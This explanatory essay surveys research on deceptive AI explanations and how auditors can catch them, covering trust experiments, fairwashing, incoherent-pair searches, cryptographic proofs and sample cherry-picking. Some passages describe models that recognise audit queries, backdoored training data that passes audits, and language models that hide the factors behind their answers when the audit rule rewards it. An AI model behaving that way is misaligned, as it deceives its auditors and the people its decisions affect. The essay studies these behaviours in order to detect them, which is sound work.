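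Participants in Fan and colleagues' study rated wrong answers slightly lower than right ones. Over all ratings, the averages work out at about 4.4 and 4.8. Fan and colleagues emphasise a smaller difference, 4.53 against 4.59, which is not statistically significant. Those averages cover only the roughly 65 percent of ratings that participants attributed to the explanation itself. They leave out many of the people who recognised an error, who would tend to say that they had relied on their own knowledge. Among ratings based on people's own knowledge, wrong answers scored 4.47 and right ones 5.76.

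The subject and the difficulty of the question mattered more.

| Questions | Trust when the answer was wrong | Trust when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology and medicine | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

People trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones on hard questions and in medicine and business. This partly supports Vadillo and colleagues' claim that attackers can more easily deceive people who can't check the answer themselves.

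Fan and colleagues also varied the type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Citations and statistics raised trust most consistently, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. The most successful combination was step-by-step reasoning with citations, a neutral tone and visual highlighting, which had a ΔT of 0.91. However, the 126 combinations averaged only about 15 ratings of right answers each, so much of the ranking was probably due to chance.

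Participants without a degree scored wrong answers only 0.19 points lower than right ones, compared with 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree and 0.59 for those with a master's. The gap was 0.14 points for people aged 18 to 24 and 0.60 for those aged 45 to 54. Some participants were probably young students who had not yet graduated, so it is hard to tell whether age or education made the difference.

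Fan and colleagues also count people who strongly trusted AI beforehand among the most vulnerable, because they gave wrong answers the highest trust ratings, 4.61 on average. But the same people rated right answers 5.78, a wider gap than in any group with less initial trust, so they were also the best at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also conflate trust with detection elsewhere, by counting any rating of 3 or below as a detected attack. They did not measure agreement, because participants never had to choose an answer.

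It also did not include wrong answers without an explanation, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with and without explanations. Its 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw reasons for it.

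| Effect on belief (points) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations strengthened the deception, but about 70 percent of the effect came from the verdict alone. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That may be partly because honest feedback often confirmed what people already believed, which left them little to change.

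In Danry and colleagues' study, scoring high on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind did not significantly protect people from deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that knowledge helped, but neither team tested what participants actually knew.

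### Warnings, training and second opinions

Lakkaraju and Bastani warned every student that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes. Most of those who saw rules without race and gender still said they would deploy the model. Because every student was warned, the study can't show whether the warning had an effect.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested more specific warnings. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. In each set of five men and five women, the model gave favourable predictions for three men and two women. One version of the model used gender directly. Another used the applicant's university, which could stand in for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants also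 saw a chart that accurately showed how much each piece of information about the applicant had affected the prediction.

The chart helped people notice the unfairness when it listed gender, but not when it listed the university. In both versions, people who saw the chart gave favourable predictions to fewer women than people who did not see it. Participants who could see that the model was unfair to women still followed it more closely, so asking only about fairness would have misrepresented their behaviour.

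Halfway through, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model's approval rate for women was only about 65 percent of its rate for men. This warning had no significant effect on people who didn't have the chart. In the university version, some participants also learned which universities were associated with women. Among those without the chart, more people then called the model unfair, but their decisions became no fairer. Decisions improved only when people had both warnings and the chart. In the gender version, people who had the chart and the warning approved more women, but the gap between men and women did not shrink significantly.

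Such warnings also require someone to have already found the bias. Mr Smith's bank would not warn about age, and an outsider could do so only after proving that the bank used age.

Even honest explanations often fail to help people judge advice better. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes many experiments in which explanations made people worse at deciding when to rely on an AI. In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven studies found that explanations or other aids improved this ability, five found that they harmed it, and six found no clear effect.

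Training people to spot faulty logic might help them resist some deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues found that a deceptive explanation of a false headline was less convincing when its reasons did not logically support its conclusion. Belief was 0.35 points lower than with a logically valid explanation, though the difference was not significant for true headlines. They recommend such training but did not test it. It would not have helped Mr Smith much, because a low income is a logical reason to refuse a loan.

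The most promising result comes from six law students whom Lakkaraju and Bastani left out of the main test. These students could explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six would have deployed it. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The tool also gave truthful answers, which a dishonest provider would have no reason to allow.

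Fan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two language models debated a question and people identified errors on subjects outside their expertise. An opposing adviser can help when the facts are open to argument, but it could not show Mr Smith how the bank's model had used his age unless it had access to that model. Fan and colleagues have not tested their own proposals, which include automatic citation checks and extra warnings on difficult questions.

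### Which attacks researchers have tested on people

The bail study comes closest to testing one of the constructions described earlier, because it replaced the real model with a flattering surrogate. The studies of LaundryML, invented trees, cherry-picked counterfactuals, models that recognise a test and disguised backdoors relied on proofs or metrics rather than recipients' reactions.

The bail study gives some reason to expect that people would accept the nightclub's invented trees, since the students judged the rules mainly by the features mentioned in them. But the students were assessing a model that would be used on other people. The participants in the other three experiments were answering exam questions, rating headlines or judging strangers' loan applications. None of them had just been refused something they had applied for, and someone who had might be more suspicious of the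 explanation.

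## Finding contradictions by asking many questions

Mr Smith has only one letter, so he has nothing to compare it with. If he had several decisions, he could look for two that contradict each other. Campaign groups test real nightclubs this way, by sending people who differ only in skin colour to the same door. Le Merrer and Trédan turned the idea into a method for catching a provider that invents a harmless model for each request.

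### Incoherent pairs

The bouncer problem is to decide, from a fixed number of requests, whether a model uses concealed features. It cannot be solved with one request. With two or more, the tester can look for an incoherent pair, which is two inputs that have the same permitted features but receive different decisions. In symbols, (p, q) and (p, q′) are an incoherent pair if C(p, q) ≠ C(p, q′). Under the bank's original rules, for example, Mr Smith's record and a copy with the age changed to 40 are an incoherent pair, because the bank refuses one and approves the other.

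Every model that uses a concealed feature has at least one incoherent pair. To prove this, Le Merrer and Trédan start with a model C that has none. They pick any value q₀ for the concealed features, such as an age of 40, and define a new model C′(p) = C(p, q₀) that always uses it. For any applicant (p, q), C must give the same decision on (p, q) and (p, q₀), since otherwise the two records would form an incoherent pair. C′ therefore makes the same decisions as C without using applicants' concealed features, so C does not depend on them either.

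A tester who tried every possible input would therefore always solve the bouncer problem, but there are usually far too many to try. Even 24 yes-or-no features allow about 16.8 million records, and real records include ages and amounts, which can take many more values. A tester who stops early without finding a pair has not shown that none exists.

This search needs only the decisions. Using the explanations can reveal a contradiction faster, since any disguised person who gets in refutes the bouncer's claim that the club does not admit disguised people. But that person might have got in because of their socks, so the counterexample does not show that age mattered. An incoherent pair does show this, because the two people match on every permitted feature.

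### The German Credit experiment

To measure how rare these pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan used a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers with 24 features each. They trained 30 small neural networks to classify customers as good or bad credit risks, and the networks were right about 77 percent of the time. They treated four features as concealed: employment, sex/status, age and being a foreigner.

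For each network, they set aside 50 customers and replaced each customer's concealed features with those of the other 49 in turn, which produced 2,450 altered profiles. They then counted how often the decision changed, since each change revealed an incoherent pair.

| Feature replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs to test, as published | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
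| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 | 368 |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 | 160 |

The published figures are the numbers of pairs a tester would have to try to be 99 percent sure of not missing a model that uses the feature. Le Merrer and Trédan do not state their formula. If each test has a probability p of revealing a pair, the chance of finding none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so 99 percent confidence requires

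n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p)

At the reported confidence level, the search takes between 107 and 1,704 pairs, a third fewer than the published 160 to 2,555. The published figures exactly match a confidence level of 99.9 percent, except that the ones for employment and age are the wrong way round. The figures were therefore probably calculated at this stricter level, and the two labels were swapped.

Finding a pair usually takes much less work than ruling one out. On average, a tester who replaces all four features finds the first pair after about 24 tests, but one who replaces only sex/status needs about 370.

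These numbers also assume that every network has the average rate, but the networks varied widely. When all four features changed, the standard deviation was 3.13 percentage points, almost as large as the average of 4.25. If half the networks were one standard deviation below the average and half were one above, 107 tests would miss the pairs in about 15 percent of networks, not 1 percent.

In a second version of the experiment, Le Merrer and Trédan gave one randomly chosen concealed feature a random value, such as an age from 18 to 100. This changed 8.09 percent of decisions. At that rate, 55 tests would be enough for 99 percent confidence. But such profiles can look artificial, and a provider that recognises them could answer them with a harmless model. It could also limit the number of requests or ban people who send too many.

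Recipients could pool their real decisions instead of inventing profiles. Without coordination, however, covering all N possible records would take roughly N × ln N people, or about 280 million for 24 yes-or-no features. A group might find one contradictory pair with far fewer people, but its members would still have to share details such as their savings and employment.

### The link to unequal treatment

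The more a model discriminates, the easier it is to find a contradictory pair. Suppose a tester picks a set of permitted features at random and submits it twice, once for a member of the disadvantaged group and once for a member of the favoured group. Let A mean that the provider approves the disadvantaged version and B that it approves the favoured one. The disparity ratio is α = P(A)/P(B). Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

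The two versions form an incoherent pair if the provider approves exactly one of them, so

P(pair) = P(A) + P(B) − 2P(A and B)

Since P(A) = α·P(B) and P(A and B) = P(B|A)·P(A), this becomes

P(pair) = P(B)(1 + α − 2α·P(B|A))

P(B|A) is the chance that the provider approves the favoured version, given that it approves the disadvantaged one. Le Merrer and Trédan examine two extremes. In one, belonging to the favoured group never hurts, so P(B|A) = 1. In the other, which they consider unrealistic, the two decisions are unrelated, so P(B|A) = P(B). The table shows the chance of a pair if the provider approves half of the favoured versions.

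| Disparity ratio | Favoured group never worse off | Decisions unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 − 1.6) = 10% | 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 − 0.8) = 50% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.2) = 45% | 0.5 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.1) = 50% |

At a rate of 10 percent, 44 tests give 99 percent confidence, and at 45 percent only 8 are needed.

If belonging to the favoured group never hurts, the formula simplifies to P(B) − P(A), the gap between the two approval rates. The nightclub admits 40 percent of younger visitors and 20 percent of older ones, so a fifth of such tests would reveal a pair. These are the tests with disguised visitors, the only people whose age affects whether they get in. Even if belonging sometimes hurts, the chance of a pair is at least as large as the gap, because P(B|A) cannot exceed 1.

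The derivation assumes that both groups have the same permitted features, but the American rule compares real groups, which usually differ in those features. If older applicants tend to have lower incomes, a bank that looks only at income could have a ratio well below 0.8 with no incoherent pairs.

### What a pair proves

Le Merrer and Trédan say that only a public relations attack can produce an incoherent pair, but their proof shows only that the model uses a concealed feature. A bank that openly told Mr Smith "we refused you because you are over 60" would produce the same pairs. A pair proves an explanation false only if the provider denied using the feature or implied that its stated reason was enough for the decision. A cherry-picked counterfactual, for example, would still be true despite such a pair.

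A provider can also discriminate without creating any pairs. Suppose the bank stops using age and instead refuses everyone from a postcode where nearly all residents are over 60. If a tester changes Mr Smith's age but not his postcode, the decision stays the same. A provider that expects this test has good reason to use such proxies.

The tester also needs to know all the model's inputs. If the bank counts previous applications without her knowledge, her second submission may get a different decision just because it is the second. She would then report a false pair. She also cannot vary a feature she does not know about. Le Merrer and Trédan mention that Facebook used up to 893 features to place ads, and they expect providers to resist publishing complete lists. Randomness in the model, or an update between two requests, could also create a false pair, though repeating both requests would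 usually expose it.

### Faster ways to search

Le Merrer and Trédan tried only simple replacements and did not rule out faster methods. Software engineers already had faster methods, because they look for the same pairs when they test their own models for bias. *Fairness Testing*, a survey first posted in 2022, describes the usual approach and traces it to a tool called Aequitas. A program first searches widely for a few pairs, then makes small changes to their permitted features to find more nearby.

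A newer tool estimates which changes are worth trying. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, raise each input by a small amount h and measure how much the model's output f changes:

gᵢ = (f(x with input i raised by h) − f(x)) / h

With 24 inputs, each set of estimates takes 25 queries. On seven datasets, the tool was about 15 times as effective as Aequitas and about 33 times as efficient as another tool that also uses only the model's outputs. But the first tool needs those outputs to be probabilities. A bank's letter gives only a yes or no, and a tiny difference in income would almost never change the answer, so nearly all the estimates would be zero.

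These programs also try to find as many pairs as possible because they are meant for developers who want to retrain a model, but a recipient needs only one pair. Many of the profiles the programs create are unrealistic. *Latent Imitator* (2023) searches for profiles that could plausibly belong to real people, which should also make them harder for a dishonest provider to recognise. It assumes that the tester has sample data and a list of the features.

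Truthful explanations can shorten the search much further. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature. If the model adds up weighted inputs, as a scorecard does, and the provider returns the closest record with the opposite decision, one query is enough. In that record, each input has changed in proportion to its weight, so the auditor only has to check whether the feature changed.

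For decision trees, the provider returns the path. The auditor changes one tested value at a time to reach new branches, until the feature appears on a path. On a credit default dataset, with trees of 234 to 1,030 nodes, this took 17 to 54 queries on average, compared with 176 to 905 for random testing.

A provider that falsifies its explanations defeats this method. The nightclub's paths never include age, so if an auditor varies her disguise and socks but not her age, all the paths she collects fit a single tree. Yadav and colleagues advise auditors to ignore explanations if the provider is likely to lie. Checking how often a stated rule holds, to within a margin Δ, takes a number of queries proportional to 1/Δ². Finding pairs that make up a share Δ of all tests takes a number proportional to 1/Δ. When Δ is 1 percent, the first task takes tens of thousands of queries and the second takes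 hundreds.

An auditor who has the whole model can sometimes prove that it has no incoherent pairs. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) joins two copies of a neural network. Both copies receive the same permitted features but separate concealed ones, and the joined network outputs 1 if their decisions differ. A solver then searches the possible routes through the network for an input that produces a 1. If it covers every route without finding one, the model has no incoherent pairs within the range of inputs considered. If it runs out of time first, the result is inconclusive. This is a serious limitation because the number of routes grows very quickly with the size of the network.

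### Which features to check

An auditor with few queries might use them to check the reasons the provider gave. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show that this rewards a provider for giving no reasons. In their setting, a language model reports how much each factor influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces a factor several times and records how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the reported number and that frequency.

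Measurements from a few tests are noisy, so even a truthful report incurs some penalty. For a factor that changes the answer half the time, the average penalty with three tests is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08. If the auditor checks only the factors that the model reports using, the model can avoid any penalty by reporting none.

Reserving part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report removes this advantage. Hiding the same factor then reduces the payoff by 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33 each time the auditor checks it, while reporting it truthfully still reduces the payoff by 0.08. Zhang and colleagues explained the payoffs to five commercial language models, which almost always switched between hiding and telling the truth as the rule changed.

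Mr Smith's bank has stronger reasons to hide age than a small penalty for noise, so better incentives alone would not make it honest. But the result shows why an auditor should test age even if none of the bank's letters mention it.

### Checking explanations with pooled decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied how an auditor could measure the accuracy of explanations. In their setting, a group of users or a campaign organisation pools the decisions and explanations that n randomly chosen people received, but cannot choose which records to submit.

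Each explanation consists of a region R around the recipient and a simple rule g that is supposed to hold inside it. When the bouncer says that the club does not admit disguised people, R contains everyone in disguise and g is "refuse". In the crowd of 100, that rule is wrong for 15 of the 20 people in the region. An explanation counts as bad if its rule is wrong for at least a share γ of the people in its region. The auditor has to estimate the share of explanations that are bad.

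The difficulty depends mainly on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. An auditor can test a rule only on people inside its region, and out of n people, about nλ will be in the smallest one. In a crowd of 100, a region that covers a fifth of visitors will contain about 20 people, while one that covers 1 in 10,000 will probably contain nobody except the recipient.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove bounds in both directions. The auditor may be off by a proportion ε₁ in applying the threshold γ and by ε₂ in the share of bad explanations, and ε is the larger of the two. For any auditing method, there is a model and a way of explaining it that make the estimate wrong at least a third of the time if

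n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are positive constants. In the other direction, they give a method that works with a number of people on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

apart from logarithmic factors. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so explanations that cover half as many people take about twice as many decisions to check.

With many features, the regions can become extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population on three nested spheres, where the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. Suppose each explanation gives a linear rule that applies inside a ball around the recipient and separates approvals from refusals with a flat boundary. For a person on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains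 at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That limit is 1 person in 19,683 with 10 features, and about 1 in 94 billion with 24.

A provider can also shrink the regions on purpose. Faithful Defense, the method that adds true but unnecessary conditions to protect trade secrets, cut the region in the earlier example from 100 people to 12. Auditing the explanation would then take about eight times as many questions.

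Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy, which goes further than their evidence. The lower bound applies to the worst-case model and explanations for each auditing method, and the spheres are an artificial example. They argue that regions are tiny for explanations of images but did not measure them, and they accept that Anchors, the rule-based method, can be audited on tables with few features. SHAP does not fit their framework. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (2026) found a similar contrast for another kind of explanation, which was very hard to audit in the worst case but manageable in the small cases it tested.

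Their auditor also has a harder task than someone who only wants to catch a lie, because estimating the share of bad explanations takes many people in many regions, while a single counterexample refutes a stated rule.

An auditor who can submit her own records avoids much of the difficulty of auditing small regions, because she can create records inside any region she likes. However small the region is, 185 records are enough to estimate how often one stated rule holds to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, by a standard bound that Yadav and colleagues use. But she needs to know what real people in the region are like, and the provider must not recognise her records as a test.

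Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think greater access to the model is the only way forward. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compared audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power, and found that more access improved performance only marginally in its three tasks. More data or computing power could partly make up for less access. Those tasks do not represent every audit, however, and access to the whole model clearly helps in proving that it has no incoherent pairs.

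### The claim of a hard limit

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (May 2026), Popoola and Sheppard claim that post-hoc explanation methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". A model is procedurally fair if it judges people from different groups by the same criteria. They say better algorithms cannot remove this limit.

The proof sketch uses the trick that fools LIME and SHAP, in which an unfair model behaves like a fair one on the records that an explanation tool submits. A tool that sees only the outputs then produces the same explanations for both models. The trick would fail against a tool that submitted records the model could not distinguish from ordinary applications.

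The formal statement also conflicts with Popoola and Sheppard's definition of fairness, which requires explanations to follow the same distribution in each group among people with the same relevant features. If two models' explanations match for every person, then under this definition both are fair or both are unfair. The sketch does show that explanations can look fair when the decisions are not, but that is a different claim and was already known from work on fairwashing.

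The limit also does not apply to the search for incoherent pairs, which uses no explanation tool. Yadav and colleagues prove that two models that give the same decision on every input depend equally on any given feature. Enough truthful answers can therefore always show whether a model uses a concealed feature.

Popoola and Sheppard are right that passing a limited test does not certify a model. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves a related result about companies that change their models after an audit. Every record the auditor leaves unchecked gives the company some room to manipulate its decisions, and she cannot rule out manipulation unless she checks nearly every record. In the paper's experiments, the changes to the models were much smaller than the worst case allows.

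## Making the provider prove that the explanation is the real one

The nightclub's trees, LaundryML's surrogates and the models that detect a test all work because nothing ties the model that someone explains or inspects to the model that makes the decisions. Researchers have tried to establish that link with cryptography and independent data, and providers can face penalties under European law. None of these remedies stops a provider from choosing among true explanations, because those already describe the real model.

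### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The bank could publish its model, but then competitors could copy it. Two cryptographic tools let the bank keep the model secret and still commit to it.

The first is a commitment. The bank feeds the model's numbers and a random number into a public function, then publishes the short string that comes out. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the bank can't later find a second model that matches it.

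The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball and doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them to his friend and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Her correct answers convince him that the colours differ, but he never learns which ball is red. Modern systems replace this exchange with a small file that a computer can check.

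Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combined the two tools to prove that a LIME explanation came from the committed model:

1. The bank publishes commitments to its model and to a secret random number. The model's general layout is public, and the settings for LIME are public or committed too.
2. The applicant sends his record and a random number of his own.
3. The bank adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate LIME's altered copies. It runs the committed model on the record and the copies, and fits the linear model.
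4. It returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out step 3 correctly.
5. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

Because neither side controls the sum, the bank can't rerun LIME until it gets a convenient answer. Repeating the whole fitting process inside the proof would be slow, so the bank supplies extra numbers that set a lower limit on the error of any possible fit, and proves that its own fit comes close to that limit.

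Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets about income and credit, using 300 altered copies per explanation. They also tested BorderLIME, a version that first looks for a nearby record with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there.

| Model and explanation | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
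| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

The applicant has almost nothing to do, but the bank needs a lot of computing power. If a bank made 1,000 decisions a day, proving LIME explanations of a neural network would keep a 64-processor server like the one in the tests busy for about 20 hours a day. The tests also used tiny models, with two layers of 16 units in the networks and five or six trees in the forests, whereas forests used in practice often have hundreds. The system does not cover SHAP or counterfactual explanations.

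### What a valid proof leaves open

The bank can prove that it ran LIME correctly even if LIME found nothing useful. In some of the tests, LIME changed each numerical entry by at most 0.2 standard deviations. If the ages of the bank's applicants have a standard deviation of 13 years, that is at most 2.6 years, so every copy of Mr Smith's record would still give an age over 60 and the bank's original rule would refuse them all. LIME would then report that no feature mattered, and the bank could prove that it had computed this empty explanation correctly. BorderLIME would do better because it would keep changing the record until it found an approval, probably at an age of about 60.

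Everyone also has to see the same commitment. If the bank sent each applicant a separate one, it could still carry out the public relations attack by committing to a different harmless model each time, and every proof would be valid.

A more serious problem is that the committed model may itself be deceptive. The bank could commit to a network that recognises LIME's artificial copies, and the proof would confirm that the bank had computed the misleading explanation properly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent a provider from training a model to give innocuous explanations. They suggest adding a proof of how the provider trained the model.

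*ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a popular program for building gradient-boosted trees. The proof shows that the committed model resulted from running the declared training method on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. But the provider still chooses the data, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider who knows the audit in advance can forge training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit and then misbehaves in use.

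### Whether the cryptographic findings of 2026 matter

ExpProof relies on a type of commitment called KZG, which uses elliptic curves. These are mathematical structures in which a certain calculation is easy to do but supposedly infeasible to reverse. Setting up KZG requires a secret number that everyone involved must then destroy. Someone who could reverse the calculation could recover that number from the public settings, then use it to open a commitment to values the bank never committed to and forge proofs.

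On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had already inferred from a warning by the US National Security Agency that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the discovery concerns elliptic curves. One of the newspaper's sources said it seemed to affect only a weaker version.

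The most relevant warning came from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. It said that today's computers could attack a system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, according to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026). Tornado Cash hides who sent a payment with zero-knowledge proofs that use a curve called BN254. Yadav and colleagues do not name their curve, but the software library they used, ezkl, normally uses BN254 too, so the published version of ExpProof is probably affected.

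An ordinary bank could not easily exploit this while the methods remain secret. The design could also still work if the curve became insecure, because other proof systems use hash functions instead, though their proofs are usually larger. Switching to the new US post-quantum standards would not be enough, because they cover encryption and digital signatures, not zero-knowledge proofs.

### Comparing answers with the auditor's own data

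Proofs need the provider's cooperation. Without it, an auditor can only send questions and judge the answers, and the provider may give her different answers than it gives its customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) examines whether she could detect this from what she already knows about the task. The paper assumes that the provider recognises all her questions and sees them together before it answers.

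The auditor checks whether the provider's answers are fair, meaning they satisfy demographic parity, and whether they are believable, meaning close to what she would expect from an honest model. A public dataset does not help as the standard for believability, because the provider can also see it and give answers that pass both checks. Such answers must exist, since otherwise she would know without an audit that the provider was unfair.

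The auditor therefore needs private data with known outcomes. She calls a model h believable if

L(h, D) < τ

where L is its error on her data D and τ is the most error she would accept from an honest provider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she knows who repaid 100 past loans and accepts up to 15 errors. The bank's real model makes 12 errors, and the bank has to change eight answers to look fair. If all eight were right, it now makes 20 errors and she catches it. If four were right and four were wrong, it still makes 12 and she doesn't.

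Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that, if every believable model is equally likely, her chance of catching a manipulation depends on the number of questions and the ratio δ/τ, where δ is the distance between the true outcomes and the nearest set of fair answers. She always catches a manipulation if δ equals τ, and never does if the true outcomes are already fair, since δ is then zero.

When the true outcomes differ between groups, a provider that really had made its decisions fairer could give the same answers as one that was lying, and she would accuse both. The theory avoids false accusations only by assuming that an honest provider's error is always below τ.

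The experiments used photographs of celebrities and employment records from Minnesota. The simulated providers applied methods that developers normally use to make models fairer, but only to the auditor's questions. The providers could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups, and nearly all the methods could hide a model's unfairness completely.

The researchers then set the auditor's limit by the accuracy of the best model they could train, and let her ask between 100 and 5,000 questions. In one of the four settings, recognising whether a person was smiling, the unfairness a provider could hide fell towards zero as the number of questions increased. In the other three, the provider could always hide some. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, as Le Merrer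 and Trédan's German credit experiment showed, so a dishonest bank would be able to hide much more unfairness.

### Cross-checking against the real service

An auditor is more likely to detect false answers if she can compare them with the decisions the provider gave to the public. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) considers a platform that gives auditors a special channel for their questions. It shows that an auditor without a second source cannot detect false answers in this channel, however many questions she asks.

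They measure fairness by the disparity ratio between two groups and require at least 0.8. The nightclub's ratio is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. If it told an auditor that it had admitted 8 of its 25 older visitors instead of 5, the ratio would be 0.32/0.40 = 0.8 and it would pass. It would have to lie about only 3 of the 20 older people it refused, or 15 percent. In general, if the real ratio is μ and the favoured group's approval rate is Y, the share of refusals it has to falsify is

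γ = (0.8 − μ) / (1/Y − μ)

This follows from the paper's own definitions. The formula printed there has a different form and gives a negative number for any real data.

To catch such lies, the auditor compares answers from the special channel with decisions from the public service. The two sources may record different details. For example, a recruitment platform's audit channel might list each applicant's sex, while its public form collects only a name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed sex from the last letter of French first names and were right 94.2 percent of the time. Even an honest platform would therefore produce some mismatches, and the auditor has to decide how many to accept.

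In a test on the Adult Income data, the real model's ratio was 0.24, and the platform had to falsify 32 percent of women's refusals to pass. When 127 of the 750 questions were cross-checks, the auditor detected the deception 70 percent of the time.

That figure is surprisingly low by the paper's own formula. If 5.8 percent of guesses are wrong, an honest platform would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks, and more than 12 would be suspicious at the usual 5 percent level. With manipulation, the formula gives a mismatch rate of

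0.32 × 0.942 + 0.68 × 0.058 = 0.34

or about 43 mismatches, which she could hardly miss. The formula treats 32 percent of all the checked answers as false, but the platform falsifies only women's refusals, so this may explain part of the difference.

Detection of lying reached 100 percent with about 340 cross-checks. But each question the auditor uses for cross-checking leaves one fewer for measuring fairness. At this setting, the reported margin of error for fairness was 57 percent, so she could be sure that the platform was lying without knowing how unfair it was.

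The auditor must also estimate the normal mismatch rate herself. If the platform could persuade her that 34 percent of name guesses were wrong, she would expect 43 mismatches from an honest platform and find nothing unusual. The platform must not recognise her when she uses the public service, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend disguising where her requests come from. They cite a real case from the 2024 European elections in which a second source proved useful, when researchers found large discrepancies between TikTok's official data channel and its public site.

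For a bank, the best second source would be its customers' letters. An auditor could submit Mr Smith's full record, without guessing anything from names, and see whether the bank's system refuses him as it did in his letter. A match would confirm that she was testing the real decisions, but not that the letter's explanation was true. She could then look for incoherent pairs with more confidence.

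### When the provider picks the sample

A provider that gives the auditor a sample of past decisions instead of answering questions can mislead her without falsifying any records. The nightclub could submit the records of all 75 younger visitors, the 5 older ones it admitted and only 10 of the 20 older ones it refused. It would then appear to admit a third of older visitors, for a ratio of 0.83.

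Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied how far a provider could take this if a supervisory authority had the full data and could check whether the sample was representative. The provider looks for the distribution P that solves

minimise d(P, Q) subject to ratio(P) ≥ t

where Q is the distribution of the full data, d measures the difference between the two, and t is the fairness ratio it wants to show. Some of their methods only give certain records a higher chance of selection. Others alter records or replace them with copies of different ones.

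The authority applied seven statistical tests, and the provider could draw 100 samples for each target and keep the best one that passed every test. The table shows the highest ratio any method achieved without being detected.

| Data | Real ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US census, employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| US census, income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
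| US census, moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
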